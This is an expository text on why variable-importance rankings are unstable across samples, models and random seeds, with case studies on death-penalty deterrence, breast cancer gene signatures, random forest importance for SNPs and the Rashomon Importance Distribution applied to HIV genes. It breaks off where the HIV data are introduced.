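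The law professors Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule nevertheless used the threshold to argue for the death penalty. In a blog post responding to them, *Deterrence and the Death Penalty*, Healy pointed to Berk's eleven state-years and predicted "the birth of a dubious stylized fact". By 2006, testimony before the Senate Judiciary Committee was citing Berk, as well as Donohue and Wolfers, against the deterrence claim. Even after the National Research Council's report, Justice Scalia cited the estimates of 14 and 18 murders prevented per execution in *Glossip v. Gross* (2015). Justice Breyer cited the Council's report in his dissent.

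Nothing published since 2020 appears to have displaced the Council's conclusion, which Berk later summarized as "can't tell". More years of data are of limited help, because most states still execute nobody in most years, and another record with zero executions adds almost no information about the slope.

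## Breast cancer gene lists that changed with the patients sampled

No single patient in the breast cancer studies mattered as much as the handful of records that decided the result in the death penalty studies, but thousands of genes predicted outcomes almost equally well. Around 2000, laboratories became able to measure the activity of thousands of genes in one tumour, and several groups published lists of genes whose activity predicted whether a patient's cancer would spread. The lists predicted outcomes in new patients, but they shared almost no genes. *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer* (Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues, 2005) reports that a list of 456 genes had 17 in common with a list of 231 and only two in common with a list of 128.

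Laura van 't Veer and colleagues in Amsterdam published the best-known list in 2002. They took 78 young patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes and recorded whether it spread to other organs within five years. They ranked about 5,000 genes by how strongly each gene's activity correlated with this outcome, and kept the top 70. To classify a new tumour, they compared its activity levels for these genes with the average levels in the good-outcome and poor-outcome groups, and chose the group it resembled more. They tested this method on 19 other patients, and a follow-up study tested it on 295 tumours.

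A gene's importance here is its correlation with the outcome, which equals its coefficient in a regression with that gene as the only input when both variables are standardized. This correlation doesn't depend on the other genes, so ten genes that carry the same information can all rank near the top.

### Same data, same method, different lists

The laboratories had used different patients, equipment and methods, any of which might explain the disagreement. Ein-Dor and colleagues removed these explanations by using only van 't Veer's data and method. The data covered 96 patients and 5,852 genes. They repeatedly drew 77 patients as a training set, keeping the original ratio of good to poor outcomes, and noted the top 70 genes each time.

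Any two groups of 77 from the same 96 patients have at least 58 patients in common. Even so, the lists from two such groups shared only 33.7 of their 70 genes on average. When Ein-Dor and colleagues used bootstrap samples instead, the average fell to 12.2. Two lists picked at random would share fewer than one gene on average, so the rankings contain information, but most of a list depends on which patients were in the study.

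They also kept the patients fixed and changed the genes. Using van 't Veer's training patients, they built one classifier from the genes ranked 71 to 140, another from those ranked 141 to 210, and so on down the ranking. Seven of these classifiers predicted as well as the one built from the top 70 genes, including the one that used genes ranked 701 to 770. The lists all come from the same patients, so their differences reflect disagreement between good models rather than sampling.

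They repeated the analysis on 1,000 random splits of the patients into 77 for training and 19 for testing. In more than 70 percent of the splits, at least one lower-ranked group did as well as the top 70 genes in both training and testing. Nineteen test patients are too few to distinguish two classifiers of similar quality, and with dozens of groups to try, some will match the top 70 by luck. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the top 70 genes have no clear advantage than that any particular group is equally good.

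Ein-Dor and colleagues give three reasons for the unstable lists. First, many genes are related to survival. Of the 5,852 genes, 1,234 passed a test that allows about 10 percent false discoveries. Second, the genes' correlations with survival are close together, like the near-ties in the blood test example. The strong ones lie between 0.3 and 0.5, and by a rough calculation the weakest of the 1,234 is about 0.24. Third, a correlation measured in 77 patients has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so a gene at 0.25 in one group of patients can easily reach 0.35 in another and rise past hundreds of other genes.

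A biologist looking for drug targets therefore has reason to look beyond the top 70 genes. Several genes with known roles in cancer ranked lower in van 't Veer's training set, including *EZH2* (92nd), *NRAS* (260th) and *IL-6* (502nd). Ein-Dor and colleagues also suggest that breast cancer may consist of subgroups, each with its own controlling gene. Such a gene could be strongly related to survival within its subgroup but only weakly across all patients. If so, a very large study could produce a stable ranking that still places the most important genes far down the list.

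### How many patients a stable list would need

A year later, Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany (2006), in *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list*, estimated the sample size a stable list would require. They treat each measured correlation as the gene's true correlation plus noise, with a variance of about

$$\frac{1}{n-3}$$

for $n$ patients. The noise then has a standard deviation of 0.10 with 100 patients and 0.03 with 1,000. From this and the spread of the true correlations, they calculate how many genes the lists of two separate studies would share. For a typical overlap of half, each breast cancer study would need several thousand patients.

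Drier and Domany (2011) report in *Do Two Machine-Learning Based Prognostic Signatures for Breast Cancer Capture the Same* that with about 100 patients, the expected overlap between gene lists is only 2 to 3 percent. This overlap is much lower than the overlap between bootstrap samples.

| Patients behind each list | Relation between the two groups of patients | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 77 | At least 58 patients in common | 48% |
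| 77 | Bootstrap samples from the same 96 patients | 17% |
| About 100 | Separate groups (calculated) | 2–3% |
| Several thousand | Separate groups (calculated) | 50% |

The bootstrap is too optimistic here because noise in the correlations from the original 96 patients makes some genes look much better than the rest. Bootstrap samples are drawn from those same patients, so they tend to favor the same genes. In one of the breast cancer datasets, the true correlations had an estimated standard deviation of only 0.07. The standard deviation of correlations measured in 96 patients would be about 0.12, so the best genes would seem to stand out far more than they really do.

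Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, found a similar pattern after combining eight datasets with 1,372 tumour samples. The overlap between gene lists rose steadily with sample size and reached 16.6 percent at 600 samples. If it kept rising at that rate, a 50 percent overlap would require roughly 1,800 patients, fewer than the 2006 estimate but many more than the early studies had.

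van Vliet, Reyal and colleagues (2008), in *Pooling breast cancer datasets has a synergetic effect on classification performance*, compared lists from six datasets that all used the same type of microarray, the device that measures gene activity. They also used a single selection method, so neither equipment nor method could explain any disagreement. For two lists from single datasets, with about 120 patients each, only 1.8 percent of the genes on either list were on both. The figure rose to 8.1 percent when each list came from two pooled datasets and to 13.1 percent with three, or about 360 patients. Pooling also tended to make the lists longer, which increases the overlap expected by chance, but the rise went far beyond that. Prediction errors in a seventh dataset tended to fall as well.

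van Vliet and colleagues checked whether the datasets disagreed because they mixed different kinds of tumour. They separated tumours with estrogen receptors from those without, and most genes still appeared on only one list. They conclude that small samples are the most likely cause, although a difference between patients that nobody recorded could also contribute.

Researchers who can't get more patients might resample the ones they have and rank genes by how often they make the list. Stefan Michiels and colleagues used resampling in 2005 to show that published lists were unstable, and some later work treated the most frequently chosen genes as a gold standard. Van Vliet and colleagues tested this approach on artificial data with 5,000 genes whose true ranking they knew. Counting appearances in the top 50, 100 or 200 gave a worse ranking than ranking the genes once on all the patients. Each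 resample uses only some of the patients, and a count ignores whether a gene came first or fiftieth. When they added up the genes' scores across resamples instead, they got essentially the same ranking as from the full data.

Their comparison puts counting at somewhat of a disadvantage, because it scored the order of all 5,000 genes and most genes rarely or never make a top 50. A researcher who needs only a short list would care less about the full order. But resampling can't add information that is missing from the original patients' data. It is more useful for measuring instability, or for controlling the number of false selections, than for finding the right order.

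Ranking sets of genes instead of single genes can also make the results more stable. *Prediction of breast cancer prognosis using gene set statistics provides signature stability* (2010) used 5,414 predefined sets, such as the genes in one biological pathway, and summarized the activity within each set. Classifiers based on the average activity of a set predicted about as well as classifiers based on single genes. Over 5,000 bootstrap samples, the ranks of the top sets varied less than the ranks of the top genes. Averaging cancels some of the noise in individual genes, but it doesn't show which genes within a set matter.

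### Why random genes predict survival

If seven other groups of genes can replace the top 70, perhaps almost any group can. Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011) tested this idea in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, using data from 295 patients at the Netherlands Cancer Institute. They started with three gene lists with no apparent connection to cancer, taken from research on laughter after meals, social defeat in mice and the location of skin cells. All three were significantly associated with survival.

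Researchers compared each of 47 published breast cancer gene lists with 1,000 random gene lists of the same length. For 28 of the published lists, the association with survival was not significantly better than for random genes, including 11 that did worse than the median random list. More than 90 percent of random lists with over 100 genes were significantly associated with survival.

Cell proliferation, the rate at which tumour cells divide, explains most of this. Doctors have long known that fast-growing tumours have worse outcomes. Venet and colleagues built an index of proliferation from 131 genes whose activity in healthy tissue rises and falls with that of a standard marker, PCNA. In the tumours, 58 percent of all measured genes were significantly correlated with this index. After they adjusted the data for proliferation, the published and random lists lost most of their association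 with survival. Removing the known cell-division genes from a list did not have the same effect, because so many other genes are also correlated with proliferation.

A simple calculation shows how weak genes can make a strong predictor. Suppose each gene has a correlation of $a$ with proliferation, and the rest of its variation is independent noise. The average of $k$ such genes then has a correlation with proliferation of

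$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2 + (1-a^2)/k}} .$$

With $a = 0.2$, a single gene predicts proliferation poorly. The average of 10 genes has a correlation of 0.54 with proliferation, and the average of 70 has a correlation of 0.86. Any other 70 genes of the same kind would do equally well, so the prediction can be stable even though the choice of genes is close to arbitrary.

*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer*, which defends a list for one subtype of the disease, raises several objections to the work of Venet and colleagues. The effects of the three unrelated lists were small, with hazard ratios between 1.8 and 2.4 (a ratio of 2 means twice the rate of death). Venet and colleagues accepted an association in either direction, whereas a biological theory usually predicts one direction. They also tested the three lists on only one group of patients, and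 a list that works by luck in one group should fail in others.

The last objection is fair for the three lists but weaker against the main result. Venet and colleagues repeated the broader comparison on a second cohort of almost 400 patients, where only about 30 percent of the published lists beat the best 5 percent of random ones. A random list that measures proliferation also doesn't predict outcomes by luck, so it should keep predicting them in new patients. The objection about subtypes is stronger, because proliferation predicts outcomes mainly in tumours with estrogen receptors. Venet and colleagues acknowledge that in other tumours, immune genes add information beyond proliferation.

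*Significant random signatures reveals new biomarker for breast cancer* (2019) tested the finding on a larger scale, with 48,000 random gene lists, and got results consistent with those of Venet and colleagues. It used the same Dutch patients, so it confirms their calculation but adds no evidence about other patients.

### Whether different lists capture the same biology

Defenders of the gene lists argued that the lists could reflect the same biology despite their lack of overlap. A biological process involves many genes, so two lists could name different genes from the same process, much as two doctors might use different symptoms to detect the same disease.

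Drier and Domany tested this claim on van 't Veer's 70 genes and a 76-gene list from Rotterdam, which have only one gene in common, cyclin E2. For each list, they looked for biological processes represented by more genes than expected by chance. Because some of the thousands of possible processes would pass this test by luck, they applied a standard correction. The only process the lists then shared was DNA replication, and it met the threshold only when they allowed a false discovery rate of 31 percent.

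Drier and Domany then tried a more lenient test, without any correction, and 18 processes passed for both lists, most of them related to cell division. Pairs of random lists shared that many processes only 1.5 percent of the time, so the two lists do have some biology in common. But when they removed the genes most closely tied to proliferation, only one or two shared processes remained, no more than random lists would produce.

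Some of the earlier support for the defence came from statistical errors. If a list contains $k$ genes from a process, the usual test calculates the probability that a random list would contain $k$ or more. One study instead calculated the probability of more than $k$. For a process with eight genes, one of them on the list, this error lowers the probability from 0.035 to about 0.0005, so a weak result looks very strong. Another study tested 304 processes without correcting for the number of tests.

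The defence therefore holds for proliferation, but researchers knew that proliferation mattered long before these lists existed. It is harder to tell whether the lists share anything else, because short lists give this kind of test little power and, as Drier and Domany accept, a single gene might be enough to represent a process. They also think that the full data behind the two lists probably reflect common processes. Van Vliet and colleagues found some support for this, because their lists shared more processes as they pooled more datasets.

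### A useful test with an unreproducible ranking

Clinicians can reply that the changing gene lists don't matter if the test works. A company now sells the 70-gene test as MammaPrint, and the MINDACT trial evaluated whether it could spare women chemotherapy. The trial enrolled 6,693 women with early breast cancer in nine European countries between 2007 and 2011. Researchers assessed each woman's risk from the 70 genes and separately from ordinary clinical features such as tumour size and grade. When the two assessments disagreed, the researchers randomly assigned the woman to receive chemotherapy or not.

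The most important group had a high clinical risk but a low genomic risk. Doctors would normally have recommended chemotherapy to these women, but the gene test suggested that they could do without it. *70-gene signature as an aid for treatment decisions in early breast cancer* (Piccart, van 't Veer and colleagues, 2021) reports the results after a median follow-up of 8.7 years. Among those who went without chemotherapy, 95.1 percent were alive and free of distant metastases at five years. The lower end of the confidence interval was 93.1 percent, above the trial's preset threshold for success of 92 percent.

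The results show the percentage of women in this group who were alive and free of distant metastases at eight years, with and without chemotherapy. The rows by age cover only women with the most common type of tumour, which responds to hormones and lacks excess HER2 protein.

| Women with high clinical and low genomic risk | Chemotherapy | No chemotherapy | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
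| All | 92.0 | 89.4 | 2.6 |
| Aged 50 or under | 93.6 | 88.6 | 5.0 (−0.5 to 10.4) |
| Over 50 | 90.2 | 90.0 | 0.2 (−4.0 to 4.4) |

Chemotherapy helped a little overall, with a hazard ratio of 0.66 and a confidence interval from 0.48 to 0.92. Chemotherapy therefore still has a small benefit for women with a low score, though some would reasonably decline it for a gain of 2.6 points. The apparent difference by age is much less certain because the two confidence intervals overlap widely. Piccart and colleagues suggest that chemotherapy may have helped the younger women by suppressing their ovaries, which other drugs can also do.

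The unstable ranking does not undermine these results, because MINDACT tested a fixed list. Once the manufacturer has chosen the 70 genes and the cut-off, a new study with different patients doesn't change anybody's score. What fails to reproduce is the claim that these are the 70 genes most closely related to the outcome, and the trial did not need that claim to be true. Venet and colleagues likewise say that their findings have no bearing on the usefulness of such tests in the clinic. (The trial didn't compare the list with 70 other genes, so it can't show that this list is better than the alternatives.)

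Trials of other gene tests have had similar results. In The ASCO Post's *Phase III OPTIMA Trial* (August 2026), the physician Jame Abraham reviewed four trials with 18,000 patients, including MINDACT. Abraham concluded that women with a favourable gene test do no worse with hormone treatment and ovarian suppression than with hormone treatment and chemotherapy, and called the results "remarkably consistent" despite the different tests. This conclusion goes beyond the findings of MINDACT, which left the question open for younger women, and OPTIMA has only four years of follow-up. Still, one would expect similar results if the tests use different genes to measure much the same thing.

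*Prediction of breast cancer prognosis using gene set statistics provides signature stability* cites a comparison of nine gene lists on seven datasets. The lists predicted about equally well overall but agreed on fewer than half of the predictions for individual patients. Kim found much better agreement, up to 94.6 percent with 300 samples, but those lists all came from one pool of data. A woman deciding about chemotherapy could therefore get different advice from two tests with the same overall accuracy. Similarly, two equally accurate models of rearrest could rate the same defendant differently.

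## Random forest rankings in genetic association studies: stable or correct?

When gene lists change with the patients sampled, as the breast cancer lists did, researchers might look for an importance measure whose rankings change less. Random forest software offers two measures, and in 2011 *Briefings in Bioinformatics* published a disagreement over which one geneticists should trust. One measure gave clearly more stable rankings on a real dataset, but simulations soon showed that its stable rankings could be wrong.

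### Two measures from one forest

Each tree in a random forest trains on its own bootstrap sample of the records. At each split, the algorithm chooses from only a small random set of variables, by default about the square root of the total number. The records left out of a tree's sample, called "out-of-bag" records, can serve as test data for that tree.

The mean decrease in accuracy is permutation importance calculated on each tree's out-of-bag records and averaged over the trees.

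The mean decrease in Gini impurity, or Gini importance, uses the training records instead. If a share $q$ of the patients in a group have the disease, the group's impurity is $G = 2q(1-q)$, which is 0.5 when half are ill and 0 when everyone has the same outcome. Suppose a split divides 100 patients, half of them ill, into one group of 50 with 40 ill and another of 50 with 10 ill. The impurity falls from 0.5 to 0.32, so the variable used for the split gets a credit of 0.18. A variable's Gini importance adds up these credits over all the splits $v$ that use it and averages over the $T$ trees:

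$$\text{Gini}_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ \sum_{v \text{ splits on } x_j} \frac{n_v}{n}\Big[G_v - \frac{n_L}{n_v}G_L - \frac{n_R}{n_v}G_R\Big] .$$

Here $n_v$ is the number of training records that reach the split, out of $n$, and $L$ and $R$ are the two groups it creates.

A fully grown tree keeps splitting until no impurity remains, even if none of the variables is related to the disease. The Gini importances therefore add up to about the same total whether the data contain a strong signal or pure noise. Permutation importance has no fixed total and averages about zero for a useless variable.

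### The exchange over stability

In genetic association studies, researchers examine single-letter differences in people's DNA, called SNPs (single nucleotide polymorphisms), to find those where one version is more common among people with a disease. Each person has zero, one or two copies of a SNP's less common version, the minor allele. People usually inherit neighbouring SNPs together, so these counts are correlated, sometimes so strongly that the count at one SNP nearly determines the count at the next.

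Calle and Urrea (2011), in *Letter to the Editor*, argued that researchers should check how stable a forest's ranking is before relying on it. According to *An experimental study of the intrinsic stability of random forest variable importance measures* (Wang, Yang and Luo, 2016), Calle and Urrea used bladder cancer recurrence data with 723 variables. They left out 10 percent of the data, ranked the variables again, and measured the overlap with the original ranking. The Gini ranking changed little, whereas the permutation ranking was completely unstable. Calle and Urrea reported the same pattern in a simulated example and recommended Gini importance.

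Kristin Nicodemus replied in the same journal later that year. She simulated data, controlling the correlation between variables and the frequency of their categories, and compared the ranking from each full dataset with the rankings from 100 random subsamples of 90 percent. Both features affected Gini importance, even when every variable had the same number of categories, so a variable could rank high for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Across subsamples, Gini importance consistently ranked common variants near the top and rare ones near the bottom. Permutation importance did not have this problem. When variables were strongly correlated, the Gini ranking was also no more stable than the permutation ranking.

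The reply removes the reason for preferring the bladder cancer ranking. If few of the 723 variables matter, most of a ranking is an ordering of noise, and a good measure should order noise differently each time. The reply does not prove that the ranking was wrong, since nobody knows which variables matter.

### Why common variants rank high

In *Random forest Gini importance favors SNPs with large minor allele frequency*, Boulesteix, Bender and colleagues (2011) tested whether the rankings were correct, rather than stable, by simulating data in which the true effects were known. They simulated 200 unrelated variants, 50 at each of four minor allele frequencies. In one scenario, none of the variants affected the disease. In a second, eight did, and for four of these each copy of the minor allele tripled the odds of disease. The table gives median importances from 100 datasets of 500 people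 in the second scenario. Permutation importances are in units of accuracy, multiplied by 100,000.

| Minor allele frequency | Gini, triples the odds | Gini, no effect | Permutation, triples the odds | Permutation, no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 | 0.51 | 88 | −4.7 |
| 10% | 3.0 | 0.76 | 246 | 0.7 |
| 25% | 5.9 | 1.3 | 670 | −3.0 |
| 40% | 7.7 | 1.6 | 909 | −2.0 |

A common variant with no effect had a median Gini importance of 1.6, slightly above the 1.5 of a rare variant that tripled the odds. With 10,000 people, Gini importance ranked every variant with a frequency of 40 percent above every variant with a frequency of 5 percent, whatever their effects, because the larger sample reduced the noise but not the bias.

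The bias arises mostly near the bottom of the trees, where each group is small. With 10,000 people, variants of all four frequencies were about equally likely to be selected in the first few splits, but the deepest splits almost never used the rare ones. A variant that is the same for everyone in a group cannot split it. In a random group of ten people, the chance that nobody carries a given allele is $0.95^{20}$, or 36 percent, if the allele's frequency is 5 percent, and practically zero if it is 40 percent. Common variants therefore get more opportunities to fit noise, and each split that does so adds to their Gini importance because the calculation uses the training records. These splits don't improve predictions for out-of-bag records, so permutation importance stays near zero.

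Statisticians had already found a related bias towards variables with many categories, in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (2007). SNPs can differ in their number of categories in practice, although some geneticists thought the bias didn't affect them because every SNP has three. A rare variant may have only two, because so few people have two copies of the minor allele. At a frequency of 5 percent, one would expect about one person in 400 to have two copies.

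Permutation importance also favours common variants when they have a real effect, as the table shows. Shuffling a 5 percent variant changes the value for only about 18 percent of people, compared with 61 percent for a 40 percent variant, so it worsens the predictions less. Boulesteix and colleagues say that whether to call this a bias depends on the point of view. The common variant is more important to someone who wants to know how much of the disease in a population a variant helps to predict, but a researcher looking for rare variants with large effects on carriers needs a different measure.

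### A measure that is reliably wrong

Suppose a rare variant has a true importance of 1 and a common variant has a true importance of 0. A biased measure adds 2 to the common variant's score, but its random errors have a standard deviation of only 0.3. An unbiased measure has random errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the two measures perform as follows.

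| Measure | Two samples give the same order | The order is right |
|---|---|---|
| Biased | 98% | 1% |
| Unbiased | 64% | 76% |
| Biased, ten times the data | 100% | 0% |
| Unbiased, ten times the data | 97% | 99% |

An analyst who chose the more stable measure would pick the biased one at either sample size, and its ranking would be reproducible but wrong. Resampling can't reveal the bias because the bias affects every resample in the same way. Analysts can detect it by simulating data with known effects, or by shuffling the outcome to break every real association and checking which variables still rank high.

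A method for ranking variables can pass a stability test without measuring how the variables relate to the outcome. In *Revisiting AI Interpretability in Precision Oncology*, Oka and Takefuji (2026) used seven methods to rank 1,936 molecular variables from 705 breast cancer patients. They then removed each method's top variable and ranked the rest again. A method passed only if the variables it had ranked 2 to 20 all moved up one place. A random forest with Gini importance failed, as did linear regression, the Lasso and two other methods. Of the two methods that passed, one ranked variables by their rank correlation with survival and the other by variance alone.

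Both rankings were certain to pass the test because they score each variable separately, so removing one variable cannot change the other scores. The variance ranking doesn't use survival and would be the same for any other outcome. A sound ranking can also fail the test, because when an important variable is removed, a close substitute should become more important.

Oka and Takefuji also report that the top 20 variables by variance gave the best predictions, with an accuracy of 88.6 percent. But 86.7 percent of the patients were alive at last follow-up, so a model that always predicted survival would have been almost as accurate. Their model identified only 23 percent of the patients who died.

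### Neighbouring variants

Boulesteix and colleagues simulated unrelated variants, which leaves out the correlation between neighbours. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, worked out its effect on permutation importance for normally distributed variables and the best possible regression. If $p$ variables each have correlation $\tau$ with the outcome and correlation $c$ with one another, the importance of each is

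$$2\left(\frac{\tau}{1-c+pc}\right)^2 .$$

A single variant with $\tau = 0.3$ has an importance of 0.18. If it belongs to a block of ten variants with $c = 0.9$, its importance is 0.002. An isolated variant with $\tau = 0.05$ scores 0.005 and ranks above all ten. (In the arrests example, shuffling gave the same answer at every correlation because the coefficients stayed fixed. Here the correlation with the outcome stays fixed, so the coefficients shrink as the block grows.)

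A real forest departs from this formula because it considers only a few variables at each split. With 200 variants, the default is 14, so the variant that affects the disease is available at 7 percent of splits. At the other splits, the algorithm can use a neighbouring variant instead, and that neighbour gains importance even though it has no effect of its own. This can help a geneticist who wants to find the right region of the genome, but it misleads one who wants to identify the variant responsible.

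### Corrections to forest importance

Boulesteix and colleagues recommended permutation importance, averaged over several shuffles to reduce the instability that Calle and Urrea had reported. They also suggested shallower trees, because single-split trees showed much less of the bias. However, trees that shallow may miss real structure in the data. Forests that choose splits by significance tests instead of impurity were slightly better at finding the variants with real effects.

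Researchers have more recently tried to correct Gini importance itself. *Local MDI+* (Liang, Rewolinski and colleagues, 2025) builds on a 2023 result by Agarwal and colleagues. A tree's predictions are the same as those of a linear regression in which each split is an input, and a variable's Gini importance is proportional to the share of variance that its splits explain in the training data. Noise scores well because a regression with enough inputs can fit anything it was trained on. The 2023 correction, MDI+, adds out-of-bag records, penalizes large coefficients, and includes the original variable as an input so that the model can represent a smooth effect.

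*Local MDI+* extends the correction to predictions for individual records, such as one patient's. In simulations, it identified the relevant variables better than the usual alternatives did, and its rankings changed least when Liang, Rewolinski and colleagues refitted the forest with different random seeds. Testing both accuracy and stability is the right approach, but refitting on the same records doesn't show how the rankings would change with new ones.

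### The same data with a different seed

A seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator. Changing it changes the bootstrap samples, the variables available at each split and, for permutation importance, the shuffles. Two analysts with identical data can therefore get different rankings. For a forest of $T$ trees, the variance of an importance estimate has two parts:

$$\text{Var}(\text{importance}) = V_{\text{data}} + \frac{V_{\text{seed}}}{T} .$$

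Importance estimates from a random forest vary for two reasons. They depend on which patients are in the sample, and this variance would remain with an unlimited number of trees. They also depend on the random seed, but growing more trees shrinks that variance towards zero. Calle and Urrea's test mixes the two, because refitting a forest to 90 percent of the data changes the trees' random choices as well as the patients. Permutation importance also involves random shuffles, so some of its instability may have had nothing to do with the patients. An analyst can check by refitting the forest to the full data with several seeds. If the ranking changes as much as it does when patients are left out, the forest needs more trees.

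Wang and colleagues refitted random forests ten times to each of 19 datasets without changing the records, and the rankings commonly differed between runs. They tended to differ more in datasets with many variables and few records, like those in most genetic studies.

Lange, Gültas and colleagues (2025), in *optRF*, ran similar tests on 45 genomic datasets from crops and chickens, and found that the number of trees had a severe effect on stability in all of them. Common software grows 500 by default. An older rule of thumb recommends ten trees per variable, which for their largest dataset would mean about 1.4 million. They instead fit a curve to the stability $s$ at a few forest sizes $t$ and extrapolate:

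$$s = \frac{1}{1 + (\theta_1/t)^{\theta_2}} .$$

Stability here is the agreement between repeated runs, where 1 is perfect agreement, and $\theta_1$ is the number of trees at which stability reaches 0.5. If $\theta_1$ were 500 and $\theta_2$ were 1, stability would be 0.5 with 500 trees, 0.91 with 5,000 and 0.99 with 50,000. The default recommendation in their software is to stop adding trees when ten more would raise stability by no more than a millionth, which in this example happens at about 70,000 trees. With that many trees, the two analysts would get nearly the same ranking from the same patients, but a new group of patients could still produce a different one.

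"Seed" can also refer to the random division of patients into training and test sets, which does change the data used to train each model. *Urinary extracellular vesicle microRNA profiles and prostate cancer biopsy outcome* (2026) uses the word this way. With one seed, 27 molecular measurements were selected in all five training sets, yet their importance on held-out patients still varied. The study warns that stability "does not by itself demonstrate biological relevance", and that repeated seeds are not independent groups of patients.

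### Retraining a neural network

Neural networks have the same problem because they start from random weights. Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics*, studied this problem in data that combine several kinds of molecule. One dataset contained measurements of proteins, lipids and metabolites in 60 samples of human lung cells, half of them infected with the 2009 pandemic influenza virus. They trained networks to recognize infection and ranked the molecules by SHAP, a method based on game theory that divides each prediction among the inputs.

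They trained each version of the network ten times on the same records, varying only the starting weights and the random switching-off of units during training. Even the molecules with the best average ranks among the 351 were in the top 1 percent in some runs and fell towards the middle in others. Some molecules that usually ranked very low occasionally came near the top, so a researcher who trained the network once could have reported one of them as a marker of infection.

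The networks ranked the molecules differently even when all of them were accurate. In a related experiment on the same cells, every network separated infected from uninfected samples perfectly on held-out data. With so few samples and so many molecules, there are probably many ways to do this. Claborne and colleagues recommend training the network several times and looking at the spread of each molecule's ranks. That would identify the molecules whose ranks depend on the network's random starting point, but it couldn't show whether the stable ones matter in other cells, because all the samples came from one laboratory cell line.

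They also added up to 4,000 columns of random noise to the metabolite data. The more noise they added, the further the rankings moved from the originals. In one design, resizing the network's layers to allow for the extra columns kept the rankings much more stable. However, the resized networks predicted worse on test data, while the original-size ones remained nearly perfect. With larger layers at the start, the original-size network had the more stable rankings.

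## Ranking genes linked to HIV activity across many resamples and models

The Rashomon Importance Distribution (RID) resamples the records and uses every good model, so it covers two sources of instability that the genetic studies mostly examined one at a time. Donnelly and colleagues applied it to human cells infected with HIV. Drugs can suppress the virus but not cure the infection, because dormant virus survives treatment in some cells. One possible cure is to wake the dormant virus so the immune system can find these cells. Current drugs wake only about a tenth of the dormant viruses that could still replicate, so researchers want to know which human genes control HIV's activity. Testing a gene's role can cost tens of thousands of dollars per donor, so a reliable short list is valuable.

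### Averaging over samples and good models

To compute RID for one variable, an analyst works through these steps:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample from the data.
2. Find every model whose error on that sample is within $\varepsilon$ of the best one's.
3. Compute the variable's importance in each of these models.
4. For each value $k$, record the share of the models in which the importance is at most $k$.
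5. Repeat for $B$ bootstrap samples and average the shares.

In symbols,

$$\widehat{\text{RID}}_j(k) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{\#\{f \in \mathcal{R}_b : \phi_j(f, D_b) \le k\}}{\#\mathcal{R}_b} ,$$

where $D_b$ is a bootstrap sample, $\mathcal{R}_b$ is its Rashomon set and $\phi_j$ is the importance of variable $j$. The result is a whole distribution, from which the analyst can take an average, a range or the share of importances above zero. Every bootstrap sample has the same weight, so a sample with ten thousand good models counts no more than a sample with ten.

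In the blood test example, suppose a tree is good if it makes at most five more errors than the best tree. The trees for A and B are both good in about 76 percent of bootstrap samples, only A's tree is good in 16 percent, and only B's is good in 8 percent. If each sample's weight is split equally among its good trees, A's importance is above zero for 54 percent of the total weight and B's for 46 percent. Replacing the one patient swaps these shares, so each changes by 8 percentage points. This is about half the 18-point change from bootstrapping a single tree, where the shares were 59 and 41 percent.

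How many bootstrap samples are enough? Donnelly and colleagues prove that the estimate at any given $k$ is within $t$ of its value for unlimited bootstrap samples, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

$$B \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t^2} .$$

For $t = \delta = 0.05$ this is $3.69/0.005$, or 738 samples. Halving $t$ quadruples the number. (The paper's own example uses 471 samples for an error of 0.075 with 90 percent confidence. By the formula 267 would do, and 471 gives 99 percent.)

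The number of records doesn't appear in this formula, so 738 bootstrap samples are enough whether the dataset has fifteen patients or fifteen million. The guarantee covers only the noise from using a finite number of bootstrap samples, not how much the answer would change with new data. It also applies to one variable at a time. For 100 variables at once, the same 738 samples guarantee an error of at most 0.075 instead of 0.05.

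### Tests on simulated data

Donnelly and colleagues tested RID on four artificial processes whose true rules they knew. They first checked whether it could separate the variables in each rule from the irrelevant ones. RID did this perfectly, but so did four other methods, three of which used an ordinary random forest. The test was also easier than real work because they assumed the number of irrelevant variables was known.

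A harder test was whether a range computed from one dataset would hold in others. For RID, this was the box-and-whisker range, the middle half of the distribution extended on each side by up to 1.5 times its width. The test compared this range with each variable's importance to the true rule in 500 new datasets generated from each process. RID's ranges contained 95 percent of these values. The other methods' ranges were about as wide, but each method missed almost all the values for at least one variable.

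They repeated this test with the margin $\varepsilon$ a quarter smaller and a quarter larger. The table shows the lowest and highest coverage for RID and for Dong and Rudin's variable importance clouds, which use all the good models but only one dataset.

| Process | Records | Variables (relevant) | Coverage, RID | Coverage, clouds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | 1,000 | 10 (4) | 90–91% | 83–90% |
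| Friedman | 200 | 6 (5) | 87–89% | 61–76% |
| Monk 1 | 124 | 6 (3) | 100% | 100% |
| Monk 3 | 124 | 6 (3) | 99–100% | 75–79% |

The 95 percent is thus an average over easy and hard problems, and a user shouldn't treat it as a confidence level. RID was also less sensitive to the margin than the clouds were, but the test changed the margin by only a quarter in either direction. That is a narrow range, given that the margins for the four processes ran from 0.01 to 0.1.

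The best evidence on reproducibility comes from the test with 50 datasets per process. Some of the model class reliance (MCR) ranges did not overlap in that test, whereas RID's ranges for the same variable always did. Overlap was measured as the length two ranges share divided by the total length they cover. On the processes with random noise, the median overlap was 0.69 for RID and below 0.55 for both the clouds and MCR. For two ranges of equal width, 0.69 means that one is shifted by about 18 percent of its width, and 0.55 means a shift of about 29 percent.

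### The gene that came first

The HIV data come from Ashokkumar, Mei and colleagues (2024), *Integrated Single-cell Multiomic Analysis of HIV Latency Reversal Reveals Novel Regulators*. The researchers infected immune cells from two uninfected donors in culture and waited three weeks for the virus to become dormant. They then gave the cells one of three drugs that can reactivate HIV, or an inactive control, and measured each cell's gene activity and how accessible its DNA was.

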